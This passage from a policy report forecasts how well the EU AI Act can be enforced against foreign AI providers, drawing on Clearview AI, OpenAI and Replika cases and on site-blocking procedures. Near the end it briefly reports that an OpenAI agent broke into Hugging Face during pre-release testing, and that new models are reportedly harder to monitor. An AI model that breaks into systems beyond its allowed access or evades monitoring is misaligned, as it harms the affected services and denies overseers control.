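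If the site is still up, the authority can use the second step of Article 14(4)(k) to require French internet access providers to block it. The legal obstacle is proportionality. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won't* discusses a harder case, in which X's own chatbot had produced undressed pictures of real people, and concludes that EU enforcers would need to meet a very high threshold because blocking X would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. The threshold is much easier to meet for a site with one unlawful purpose, which contains very little lawful speech. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice accepted the blocking of a film piracy site and required only that the block seriously discourage people from visiting.

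How long would all this take? Suppose the authority needs two weeks to test the site and prepare its case. If it treats the case as urgent and gives the provider, then the app store and host, and then the access providers one week each, the site goes dark in France after

2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 weeks

If it hears the provider for ten working days and then allows the maximum of 15 working days to comply, the total is

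2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9 weeks

A court's approval would add to either figure. If nobody objected, the other member states would have to follow. That would be a decent result for a first attempt, and far better than two years for Clothoff. But it would not identify the people behind the site. The authority would also have to check regularly whether the same service had come back under another name.

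### Weights that people have already downloaded

None of these steps works on a model that runs on the user's own computer. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anybody use and copy them. While Kamp was trying to get the app out of German stores, any company in Germany could run R1 on its own servers and send no data to China. The open weights therefore went some way towards addressing her complaint, but they make enforcement harder when the fault is in the model itself.

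The repository is the obvious target. Hugging Face is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act, so it has to deal with notices and orders. But the legal basis for an order against a file of weights is weak. The new ban covers AI systems, including open-source ones, and a bare model is not a system until somebody adds at least an interface. The Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, but that order goes to the developer. A repository that received a notice about a bare model could argue, much as Apple and Google might have done over DeepSeek, that the illegality was far from obvious. That argument would be weaker if the file came with ready-made software for undressing people.

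Removing a model from a repository does not remove the copies people have already made. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models, without giving a reason. Other users uploaded copies to the same site, and the model stayed in use. Its main file is about four gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

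The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection describes a similar difficulty with removing personal data from a trained language model. Removal can require deleting or retraining the whole model and, once the model is published, every copy of it. The commissioner concludes that an objection must take effect before training starts, because it may achieve nothing afterwards.

Under the Omnibus, a provider need only take reasonable corrective measures when somebody gets round its model's safeguards, and the recitals let an authority consider whether the provider released the system as open source. A developer that published an image model with working filters would therefore probably not break the ban merely because it can't repair the copies. Anyone who removes the filters and offers the result to the public becomes the provider of a new system and is responsible for it.

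A withdrawal order can still change what later users do, and companies with an address in the EU are the easiest to influence. Much business software fetches a model by name from a repository, so deleting the model's page breaks some installations at once. A company with a legal department is also unlikely to build a new product on a model that the Commission has withdrawn. But the order doesn't automatically make systems already built on the model unlawful. If a Spanish firm already runs the model in a recruitment tool, the Spanish authority has to show that the tool itself breaks the rules before ordering the firm to switch it off.

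If a foreign company runs the downloaded model as a web service, the authority would have to pursue the company through app stores, hosts and access providers, as with the untraceable image generator. The order against the original developer would not shorten the procedure much.

If people who keep a copy for private use make illegal pictures with it, that is a matter for the police, as it was in Almendralejo.

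## Whether penalties reach a company with no assets in the EU

If authorities block a site like the untraceable image generator, its operator only loses some customers. Lawmakers rely on fines to make breaking the rules expensive, and the AI Act allows very large ones. But fines are much harder to collect from a company whose offices and bank accounts are all outside the EU, as European data protection authorities have found since 2022.

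### The maximum fines

Article 99 of the AI Act caps the fines for breaches involving AI systems, and Article 101 caps the fines the Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose models. The table applies these caps, as given in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, to two invented companies.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Company with €10 billion turnover | Small firm with €4 million turnover |
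|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | €700 million | €280,000 |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency | €15 million or 3 per cent | €300 million | €120,000 |
| Misleading an authority | €7.5 million or 1 per cent | €100 million | €40,000 |
| Duties of model providers (Article 101) | €15 million or 3 per cent | €300 million | €15 million |

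The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Article 101 doesn't lower the maximum for smaller companies, so a tiny model developer could in theory be fined up to €15 million, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Several countries can fine the same company, but each must take into account fines the others have already imposed for the same breach.

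### Why a fine stops at the border

If a company in Lyon doesn't pay a fine, the French state can take the money from its bank account. To collect from a company whose assets are all in Toronto, it would need a Canadian court. Courts in Canada and the United States follow an old rule against enforcing other countries' penal laws, and no general treaty overrides it for administrative fines. The Hague Convention of 2019 on foreign judgments covers only civil and commercial matters. A customer who wins damages from the Toronto company in France may therefore be able to collect them in Canada, but the French state probably can't collect its fine.

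A company with no office in the EU may still be owed money there, which an authority could try to seize. Its customers may owe it a yearly fee, and an app store's Irish company may hold subscription money not yet passed on to the developer. National law often lets a public creditor claim such debts, though an authority in one member state would need help from another to reach money held there. This approach appears untested against an AI provider. It would also work only while the provider keeps selling in the EU, because a company that stops will soon have nothing left there to seize.

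### Clearview AI

The best-documented test is the case of Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from websites and social networks and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture, and the software returns other pictures of the same person with links to the pages they came from. In May 2021 four campaign groups complained to regulators in five European countries, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. All the decisions below rest on the GDPR or the UK version of it.

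| Country | Decision | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, name an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting, delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting, delete within two months |
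| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data, name an EU representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The second French sum, €5.2 million, was a penalty for 52 days of delay at €100,000 a day. Clearview had two months to show that it had complied but sent nothing, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), a notice from the board of EU data protection authorities. The EU fines and that penalty add up to €95.7 million, or €100.8 million if Clearview also owes the full Dutch penalties.

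There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reported that the French and Greek regulators had failed to collect their fines, and Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* reports that the Greek authority could not even deliver its decision. In April 2025 the Italian fine was unpaid and the Italian data were still on Clearview's servers (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*). Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority's board, was asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to help formally serve the decision on the company. He hoped that an American judge might then order Clearview to comply, though the old rule on penal laws makes that doubtful. He also regretted that no international convention covered the case.

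Clearview's conduct seems to have changed very little. The Austrian authority put its database at more than 30 billion images in May 2023, and it grew to 50 billion by September 2024 and more than 60 billion a year later. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" (Biometric Update, *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*). He argued that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and so was not subject to the GDPR.

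If Clearview has no customers in the EU, it is already out of the European market. Regulators helped keep it out by acting against potential users, as Sweden did in 2021 when it fined its own police for using the software. But this protects Europeans only from searches by European customers. Clearview earns its money from customers such as American police forces, which can still search for a face it copied from a French website.

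The fines together came to nearly half of the roughly $225 million that Clearview was worth in January 2024, so their size was not the problem. Plaintiffs in a US privacy class action did better with a smaller claim. Clearview couldn't pay them in cash, so in 2025 it settled by giving them a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at that valuation (Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*). The plaintiffs receive money only if Clearview goes public, is sold or fails, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the deal didn't oblige the company to change its practices. But Clearview can't ignore the settlement, because a court in its own country approved it.

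### The British appeal and the criminal complaint

Clearview challenged only the British decision. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling and accepted three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal, according to the regulator's own statement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified.

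Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The GDPR covers a foreign company without European customers if it monitors the behaviour of people in Europe. According to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), the judges have to decide whether Clearview does this itself, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers and, if so, whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law. No judgment had appeared by early December. Even a win for the regulator would leave the fine undecided, four and a half years after the regulator imposed it.

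Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business. In 2022 its chief executive said the company couldn't tell which people in its database lived in France, so an order to remove one country's residents might force it to remove far more people. The company evidently takes some European orders seriously, even if it doesn't treat those from the EU that way.

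Campaigners have turned to criminal law. On 28 October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The complaint relies on a section of Austria's data protection law that makes certain breaches a crime, and noyb hopes that managers will risk arrest if they travel to Europe. No charges appear to have followed so far. The Dutch regulator has also considered holding directors personally liable. The maximum sentence under the Austrian section is one year, and US extradition treaties generally require an offence that carries more than a year, so managers are probably at risk only if they travel.

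The AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, which describes what Clearview does. But the Act covers a foreign provider only if it places a system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. It has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule covering foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. If Clearview really has no European customers, market surveillance authorities probably have even less power over it than the data protection regulators it has ignored.

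### OpenAI and Replika in Italy

The Garante has also taken on two American AI companies with many European users. The lawsuit over its fine on OpenAI shows that a company behaves differently when it has something to lose in Europe. After ChatGPT's four-week suspension in spring 2023, the Garante opened proceedings for a fine in January 2024. That November it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, which secured the Italian state's money while the case ran (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

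On 18 March 2026 the same court annulled the decision. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator recognised in February 2024 as the company's EU establishment. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its only or main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. The court held that the Garante should have passed the pending case to Ireland, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the result as a defeat on the merits in practical terms.

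A provider couldn't use this exact defence under the AI Act, because opening an office in Dublin doesn't change who supervises its system. But it could raise a similar one, because which authority is competent often depends on who made the underlying model. A national authority might also lose years of work in court if it got this wrong, or if the provider joined the model developer's corporate group during the case.

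The suspension of ChatGPT achieved far more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI added the new privacy notices, the age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The fine came 19 months after the suspension, and the court struck it down 16 months later. The Irish regulator got results from Meta and X without fining them, according to the same article. In 2024 Meta paused its AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train its chatbot Grok after the regulator went to the High Court. Both companies have Irish subsidiaries that a court can give orders to.

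Replika, a companion chatbot from the San Francisco start-up Luka, is a closer match for most foreign AI services. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended it in February 2023, citing risks to children, and in 2025 fined Luka because it had lacked a legal basis for using people's data and had no age check (Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025)). The fine was €5 million, and the Garante also ordered Luka to bring its data processing into line with the law (EDPB's *AI*).

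Within days of the suspension, Luka restricted sexual conversations for users everywhere, and the Garante conditionally lifted its ban that summer. These changes came two years before the fine but were incomplete, because the 2025 decision still found faults in the age check. It isn't publicly clear whether Luka has paid. If it hasn't, Italy would face much the same problem as with Clearview, except that Luka has European subscribers to lose.

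### Help from foreign governments

An authority that can't act in another country can ask that country's government for help. The EU does this routinely for dangerous goods. Since 2006 the Commission has passed alerts about products from China to the Chinese authorities, which try to trace the manufacturer and report back. In the early years they took measures in about half of the cases they investigated, and often could not find the company in the rest. The arrangement may have removed some bad factories from the trade, but Chinese goods still make up a large share of Safety Gate alerts. In 2018 the Commission also agreed with Canada's health ministry to exchange information about dangerous consumer products.

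Both arrangements let authorities share warnings, but neither helps them collect fines. They could cover a talking toy, which is a consumer product, but not a recruitment tool. The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets the Commission approve checks by a foreign government on products before they are exported to the EU. Since the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, such checks could in theory cover them too, but a web service has no point of export where it could be checked.

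Cooperation on AI itself consists mostly of research. The AI Office belongs to an international network of government AI safety institutes that was founded in 2024. Its members, which include Canada but not China, test models together and compare methods. The network could help the AI Office understand a model, but its members have no duty to enforce each other's laws. The Toronto company would have broken EU law but perhaps no Canadian law, so a Canadian regulator might have no grounds to act.

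### Pressure from the US government

Cooperation with the United States has become harder for political reasons. In February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum that called foreign fines on American companies "overseas extortion" and told officials to consider tariffs in response. In August 2025 the FTC, whose help Scorza was seeking, warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to comply with European rules.

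In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, delayed a fine on Google over its advertising business. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. In December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted that law.

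American officials say that the EU's digital rules single out American companies and censor their users. The Commission replies that the rules bind every company that operates in the EU, wherever it comes from, and aren't negotiable. Past fines partly support the claim that the rules apply to everyone, because the Commission has fined Temu, and the Irish regulator fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million in 2025. But rules aimed at the largest platforms inevitably fall mostly on American ones.

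European authorities have continued to fine American companies. The Irish data protection authority, for example, fined Google €403 million in September 2026 (Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026)). The Google advertising case suggests that trade pressure can delay a decision, but it is much harder to tell whether such pressure has reduced a fine or discouraged an authority from opening a case. It is also unclear whether trade pressure caused the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, because dozens of European executives had asked for a delay too and the standards were late.

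US pressure against EU fines mainly protects companies whose assets the EU can reach. The US government has no need to defend Clearview from fines it doesn't pay. The EU could collect an AI Office fine on OpenAI, so that fine would be much more likely to cause a trade dispute.

### What exclusion costs a company

If foreign fines often can't be collected, the real penalty may be losing the European market. The Italian cases support this for services with many users, but they also show that a company that gives in can return quickly, which weakens the penalty.

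Suppose that the Toronto company, with a turnover of €4 million, earns €400,000 a year from EU customers, and that complying with the AI Act would cost it €100,000 a year. It could ignore the Act until somebody notices. If an authority then shut it out, and it fixed its system and returned after four weeks, as OpenAI did, the absence would cost it

€400,000 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ €31,000

The company's €31,000 loss from exclusion is less than a third of what it saved by ignoring the Act for a year. An exclusion that a company can end in a month gets the product corrected, but it gives other companies little reason to comply before an authority contacts them, because they would expect to lose less than they saved. If an authority could collect a maximum fine of €120,000, the loss would rise to €151,000, but the company could still expect to profit from waiting unless its chance of being caught within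 a year were above about two thirds.

Lost trust can matter more than either sum. Employers that suspend a recruitment tool after a regulator's warning may sign with a competitor before the four weeks are over. ChatGPT kept growing after its suspension in Italy, which suggests that consumers are more forgiving.

The threat also depends on a company earning money in Europe. Clearview says it earns none there. A developer that gives its model weights away earns nothing from European downloads, although it may care about its reputation or sell access to the same model. The operator of an anonymous undressing site does earn money in Europe, but can't regain its market by complying.

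If a company wants to return to the EU market, the AI Act doesn't seem to let an authority keep its service out until it pays the fine. Restrictions under Article 79 apply to systems that break the rules, so once the provider has corrected the system, the authority has little ground for keeping it out, even if the fine is unpaid.

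## A forecast for each kind of foreign provider

Authorities have little time to build an enforcement record before the end of 2029. By then the high-risk rules will have applied for only 25 months to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and for 17 months to AI in products. By early December 2026 no national authority appeared to have announced an AI Act case against a foreign provider. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices on 18 November at the AI Board, their coordinating body, so some work is going on without public announcements. For now, a forecast has to rely on the enforcement record for goods and on data protection cases.

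### What carries over from goods

The shortage of product-safety inspectors will also affect enforcement of the AI rules. National authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, but the Commission still calls market surveillance insufficient, according to Ashton. AI inspectors will be even scarcer. Even Germany expects only a little over 60 extra staff for all its duties under the Act.

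The gaps between countries in product-safety enforcement will probably carry over to the AI Act too. Greece, which sent no Safety Gate alerts in 2025, was among the six states that had appointed no AI authority by June 2026. The chosen authority's experience also matters. France's draft law, according to the Future of Life Institute, gives the coordinating role to its consumer authority, which had the Wish app removed from the app stores in 2021. Italy gave the main role to its cybersecurity agency, but its data protection authority acted against DeepSeek, OpenAI, Replika and Clothoff. Italy may therefore keep bringing important cases against foreign AI services under laws other than the AI Act.

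As with goods, inspectors will depend on intermediaries, but these will be app stores, hosts and business customers instead of marketplaces and importers. Foreign providers will also meet the formal duties before the substantive ones. Marketplaces soon registered with Safety Gate, but many of their listings stayed incomplete. AI providers will probably register, name a representative and tell users they are talking to a machine well before they do much about bias. The first compliance statistics under the AI Act are therefore likely to make the systems look better than they are.

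### What does not carry over

Foreign AI providers are far fewer than imported goods, so authorities could check a much larger share of them. Customs checked about one imported item in 15,000 in 2025. If 1,000 foreign vendors sell high-risk software in the EU, and ten active authorities each complete five investigations a year, those 50 investigations would cover 5 per cent of the vendors, about 750 times the customs rate. The numbers of vendors and investigations are guesses, but the difference would still be large if both were wrong by a factor of ten.

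Remote testing and instant updates also help the authorities. Because a few companies dominate the chatbot market, a single case can protect millions of people.

But hidden bias takes much longer to prove than a banned ingredient, and test results go out of date when the provider changes the model. Customs also can't hold a web service at the border until its provider replies.

### Four steps in a row

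Enforcement succeeds against a foreign provider only if four things happen in order:

1. An authority finds the breach.
2. It identifies somebody it can reach, such as the provider, a representative, a customer or an app store.
3. The provider corrects the system, or the supply stops.
4. The change lasts for at least six months.

A breach counts here only if it harms or misleads people, so a missing form doesn't count. The authority must act under the AI Act or the product law that the Act borrows from. A letter counts as enforcement if the provider then changes its system.

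The American recruitment tool that ranks women below equally good men shows how the steps combine. The probabilities from here on are judgements, not measurements, and a reader with the same evidence could reasonably choose different ones.

- Found: 15 per cent. At 50 investigations a year, authorities would examine about a tenth of the vendors by the end of 2029. Inspectors will pick suspicious vendors first, which raises the figure, but some investigations will miss a hidden bias.
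- Reachable: 90 per cent. The vendor's customers have addresses in the EU and a duty to cooperate.
- Changed: 75 per cent. The authority can order employers to stop using the tool, and most vendors would rather repair it than lose them. Some will go to court, as OpenAI did in Italy.
- Lasting: 70 per cent. Italy's data protection authority still found fault with Replika's age check two years after it had suspended the app.

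Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so they can be multiplied:

0.15 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.07

An unlawful tool of this kind thus has about a 7 per cent chance of a lasting correction by the end of 2029. The figure is low mainly because the first step, finding the breach, is unlikely to succeed. If the other three steps (representatives, orders and follow-up) always succeeded, the chance of a lasting correction would rise only to 15 per cent. Doubling only the chance of finding the breach would raise it to 14 per cent.

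The same method gives these results for the other kinds of provider, with imported goods split by how they arrive:

| Foreign provider | Found | Reachable | Changed | Lasting | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with an EU office | 60 | 99 | 75 | 85 | 38 per cent |
| Vendor of high-risk software to EU organisations | 15 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 7 per cent |
| Maker of goods with AI, sold through an importer | 30 | 95 | 80 | 70 | 16 per cent |
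| Maker of goods with AI, sent by direct parcel | 30 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 4 per cent |
| Small app in an app store | 30 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 9 per cent |
| Web-only service with no EU presence | 60 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 5 per cent |
| Developer of an open-weight model | 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 2 per cent |

These are chances per breach and don't account for how many people each system affects. Large developers serve most European chatbot users, so the share of users whom enforcement protects should be well above the average of the last column.

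### The six kinds

The ranges in the next table come from halving and doubling the probability of the weakest step. For large developers, the probability of finding a breach can't double, so their range assumes that it lies between 45 and 75 per cent.

| Foreign provider | Who is responsible | Likely outcome by the end of 2029 | Chance of success | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with an EU office | Mostly the AI Office | Negotiated changes, few fines | 28–47 per cent | Whether the AI Office can check what companies tell it |
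| Vendor of high-risk software | Mostly national authorities | Papers in order, little proof of bias | 4–14 per cent | How many investigations take place |
| Goods with AI | National product authorities | Recalls through importers; parcels slip through | 8–32 per cent (importer), 2–7 per cent (parcel) | Whether anybody tests the AI |
| Small app in an app store | National authorities, or the AI Office if the developer made the model | Some removals, some quick fixes | 5–19 per cent | How stores treat the first orders |
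| Web-only service | The same split as for small apps | Blocks, followed by copies under new names | 2–9 per cent | Whether authorities keep watching |
| Open-weight model | The Commission for the model, national authorities for systems built on it | Better documents, copies still in use | 1–4 per cent | Whether business users drop a withdrawn model |

**Large developers.** The AI Office can always reach these companies, and they have too much business in Europe to leave. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT within weeks when Italy suspended it. The AI Office will have more trouble finding out what happens inside them. The Commission's safety unit had about 40 people this autumn (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during that stage.

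In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups call for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. The Commission is also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the 60 per cent in the first column could fall during the forecast period, even if the AI Office hires more people. American trade pressure would affect the third step, more often by delaying it than by making the EU give up.

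**Vendors of high-risk software.** Most of these companies will have their compliance documents in order by 2029, because their customers will ask for them. Hidden discrimination will seldom be discovered. From 2 December 2027, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority will therefore learn about such tools, including foreign ones, without asking any vendor. Ordinary private employers like the logistics company in Zaragoza aren't covered, so credit tools will be easier to find than recruitment tools.

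The exemption for older systems, however, limits enforcement. In the first year or two, inspectors may find that it protects many of the tools they most want to examine.

**Goods with AI inside.** A market surveillance authority can buy a talking toy and test it by talking to it for an afternoon. Consumer groups will do some of this testing on their own, as PIRG did with the Kumma bear. If an importer brought the toy into the EU, the authority can issue orders to that company and stop its stock from being sold. This is the situation product inspectors know best, and it has the second-highest figure in the table. When sellers ship the toy directly to buyers, the marketplace will usually take the listing down, but sellers can relist the same toy under another name.

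**Small apps.** Anyone who installs the app can see many breaches, such as a companion chatbot never disclosing that it is a machine. But few officials will be looking, and nobody knows how many such apps exist. They may get more attention, since the AI Act's Advisory Forum of companies and civil society discussed AI companions in November as a possible topic for its advice. Apple and Google will probably obey orders, as they did over Wish, but a missing notice may not be a serious enough risk to justify an order. A developer can also publish a new app under a new name soon after a removal.

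**Web-only services.** Undressing sites advertise what they do, so they are the second-easiest breach to find, after a missing notice. France or Spain could probably get its first such site blocked within a few months. The site would then return at another address, and somebody would have to repeat a shorter version of the procedure. The 30 per cent estimate for lasting change is based on the assumption that most authorities will do this once or twice and then stop. Legitimate services with paying European customers will comply more often than the table suggests, because they have a reason to negotiate.

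**Open-weight models.** The Commission may get a foreign developer to publish a missing summary of its training data, which would be a success for copyright holders. The summary won't fix copies of the model that people have already downloaded. The useful cases against a dangerous open model will be those that national authorities bring against European companies that build on it. These are easier to win, but they are against domestic providers, so they don't count as enforcement against foreign ones.

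### Predictions that can be checked

The following events would be public, so anyone can compare these predictions with what happens.

| Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 member states have appointed both kinds of AI authority | 31 December 2027 | 40 per cent |
| A national authority announces a prohibition, restriction or withdrawal under the AI Act against a provider with no EU establishment | 31 December 2027 | 50 per cent |
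| Apple or Google removes an AI app after an order from a market surveillance authority under the AI Act | 31 December 2028 | 55 per cent |
| The Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose model | 31 December 2028 | 40 per cent |
| A national authority fines a provider with no EU establishment under the AI Act | 31 December 2029 | 55 per cent |

The appointments are already more than a year late. Poland's law had passed only the lower house of parliament by June, and the Dutch law was a draft, according to the Future of Life Institute. Most of the remaining states will finish by the end of 2027, but the first prediction would fail if even one did not.

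The first national measure will most likely target an undressing service, because the ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and hardly any politician will defend the provider. The same case could produce the first app removal and the first national fine. Authorities could easily announce a fine but would struggle to collect it. Given Clearview AI's record, the chance that the provider has paid one in full by the end of 2029 is about 10 per cent.

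The Digital Services Act is a rough guide to how fast the Commission acts. The first very large platforms had to comply in August 2023, and the Commission imposed its first fine under that law, on X, about 27 months later, in December 2025. The same interval from August 2026 ends in November 2028. The probability is below one half because the AI Office has a small team and prefers dialogue.

### How far pending reforms would move the forecast

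The European Product Act would help most with parcels. A duty on marketplaces to keep removed goods from coming back could double the chance that a removal lasts, which would raise the figure for direct parcels from 4 to about 7 per cent. The draft would also give customs new digital tools to identify non-compliant imports (Kroet, 2026, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*). But the EU institutions had planned to agree on the law only by the end of 2027, assuming the Commission would propose it by September 2026. The present Market Surveillance Regulation took two years from adoption to full application, and a similar period would delay the new duties until about 2030.

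Inside Energy & Environment's *A Product Market Surveillance Authority for the European Union* (2026) reports that the Commission has also raised the idea of an EU market surveillance authority in its public consultation. Orgalim's version is the most interesting for AI. Ashton notes that Orgalim wants the authority to check products sold to businesses. If its remit included software, the chance of finding a biased recruitment tool might rise from 15 to 25 per cent, and the overall figure from 7 to about 12 per cent. The authority is unlikely to be working before 2030 either.

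The consumer law package of November 2026 would affect small apps. Xinhua reports that it would require non-EU companies to appoint a representative, and would let the Commission itself investigate large consumer cases and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. At present the Commission can only coordinate national authorities in such cases. Its new powers would cover manipulative design, a likely complaint about companion chatbots. These changes might raise the forecast for apps from 70 to 80 per cent at the third step and from 9 to 11 per cent overall. The forecast for web-only services would hardly change, because an anonymous undressing site would ignore the duty to appoint a representative.

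An international agreement could in principle matter more, since no reform inside the EU can make a Canadian court collect a French fine. According to Uuk, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact in the hope that the midterm elections have weakened President Trump. The EU also supports a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. But monitoring falls far short of countries enforcing each other's orders, and there is perhaps a 5 per cent chance of a binding agreement to do that by the end of 2029.

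Lawmakers could also weaken the system. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a December 2026 overview for privacy professionals, expects the trend towards simpler digital rules to continue. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the EU postpones the listed high-risk rules again. A one-year delay would leave 13 months for investigations instead of 25 and cut the forecast for recruitment tools to about 4 per cent.

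Hiring more AI investigators would have a quicker effect than any of the new laws. If member states doubled the number of trained investigators by early 2028, they could roughly double the number of unlawful recruitment tools they find, and they already have the legal power to do it.
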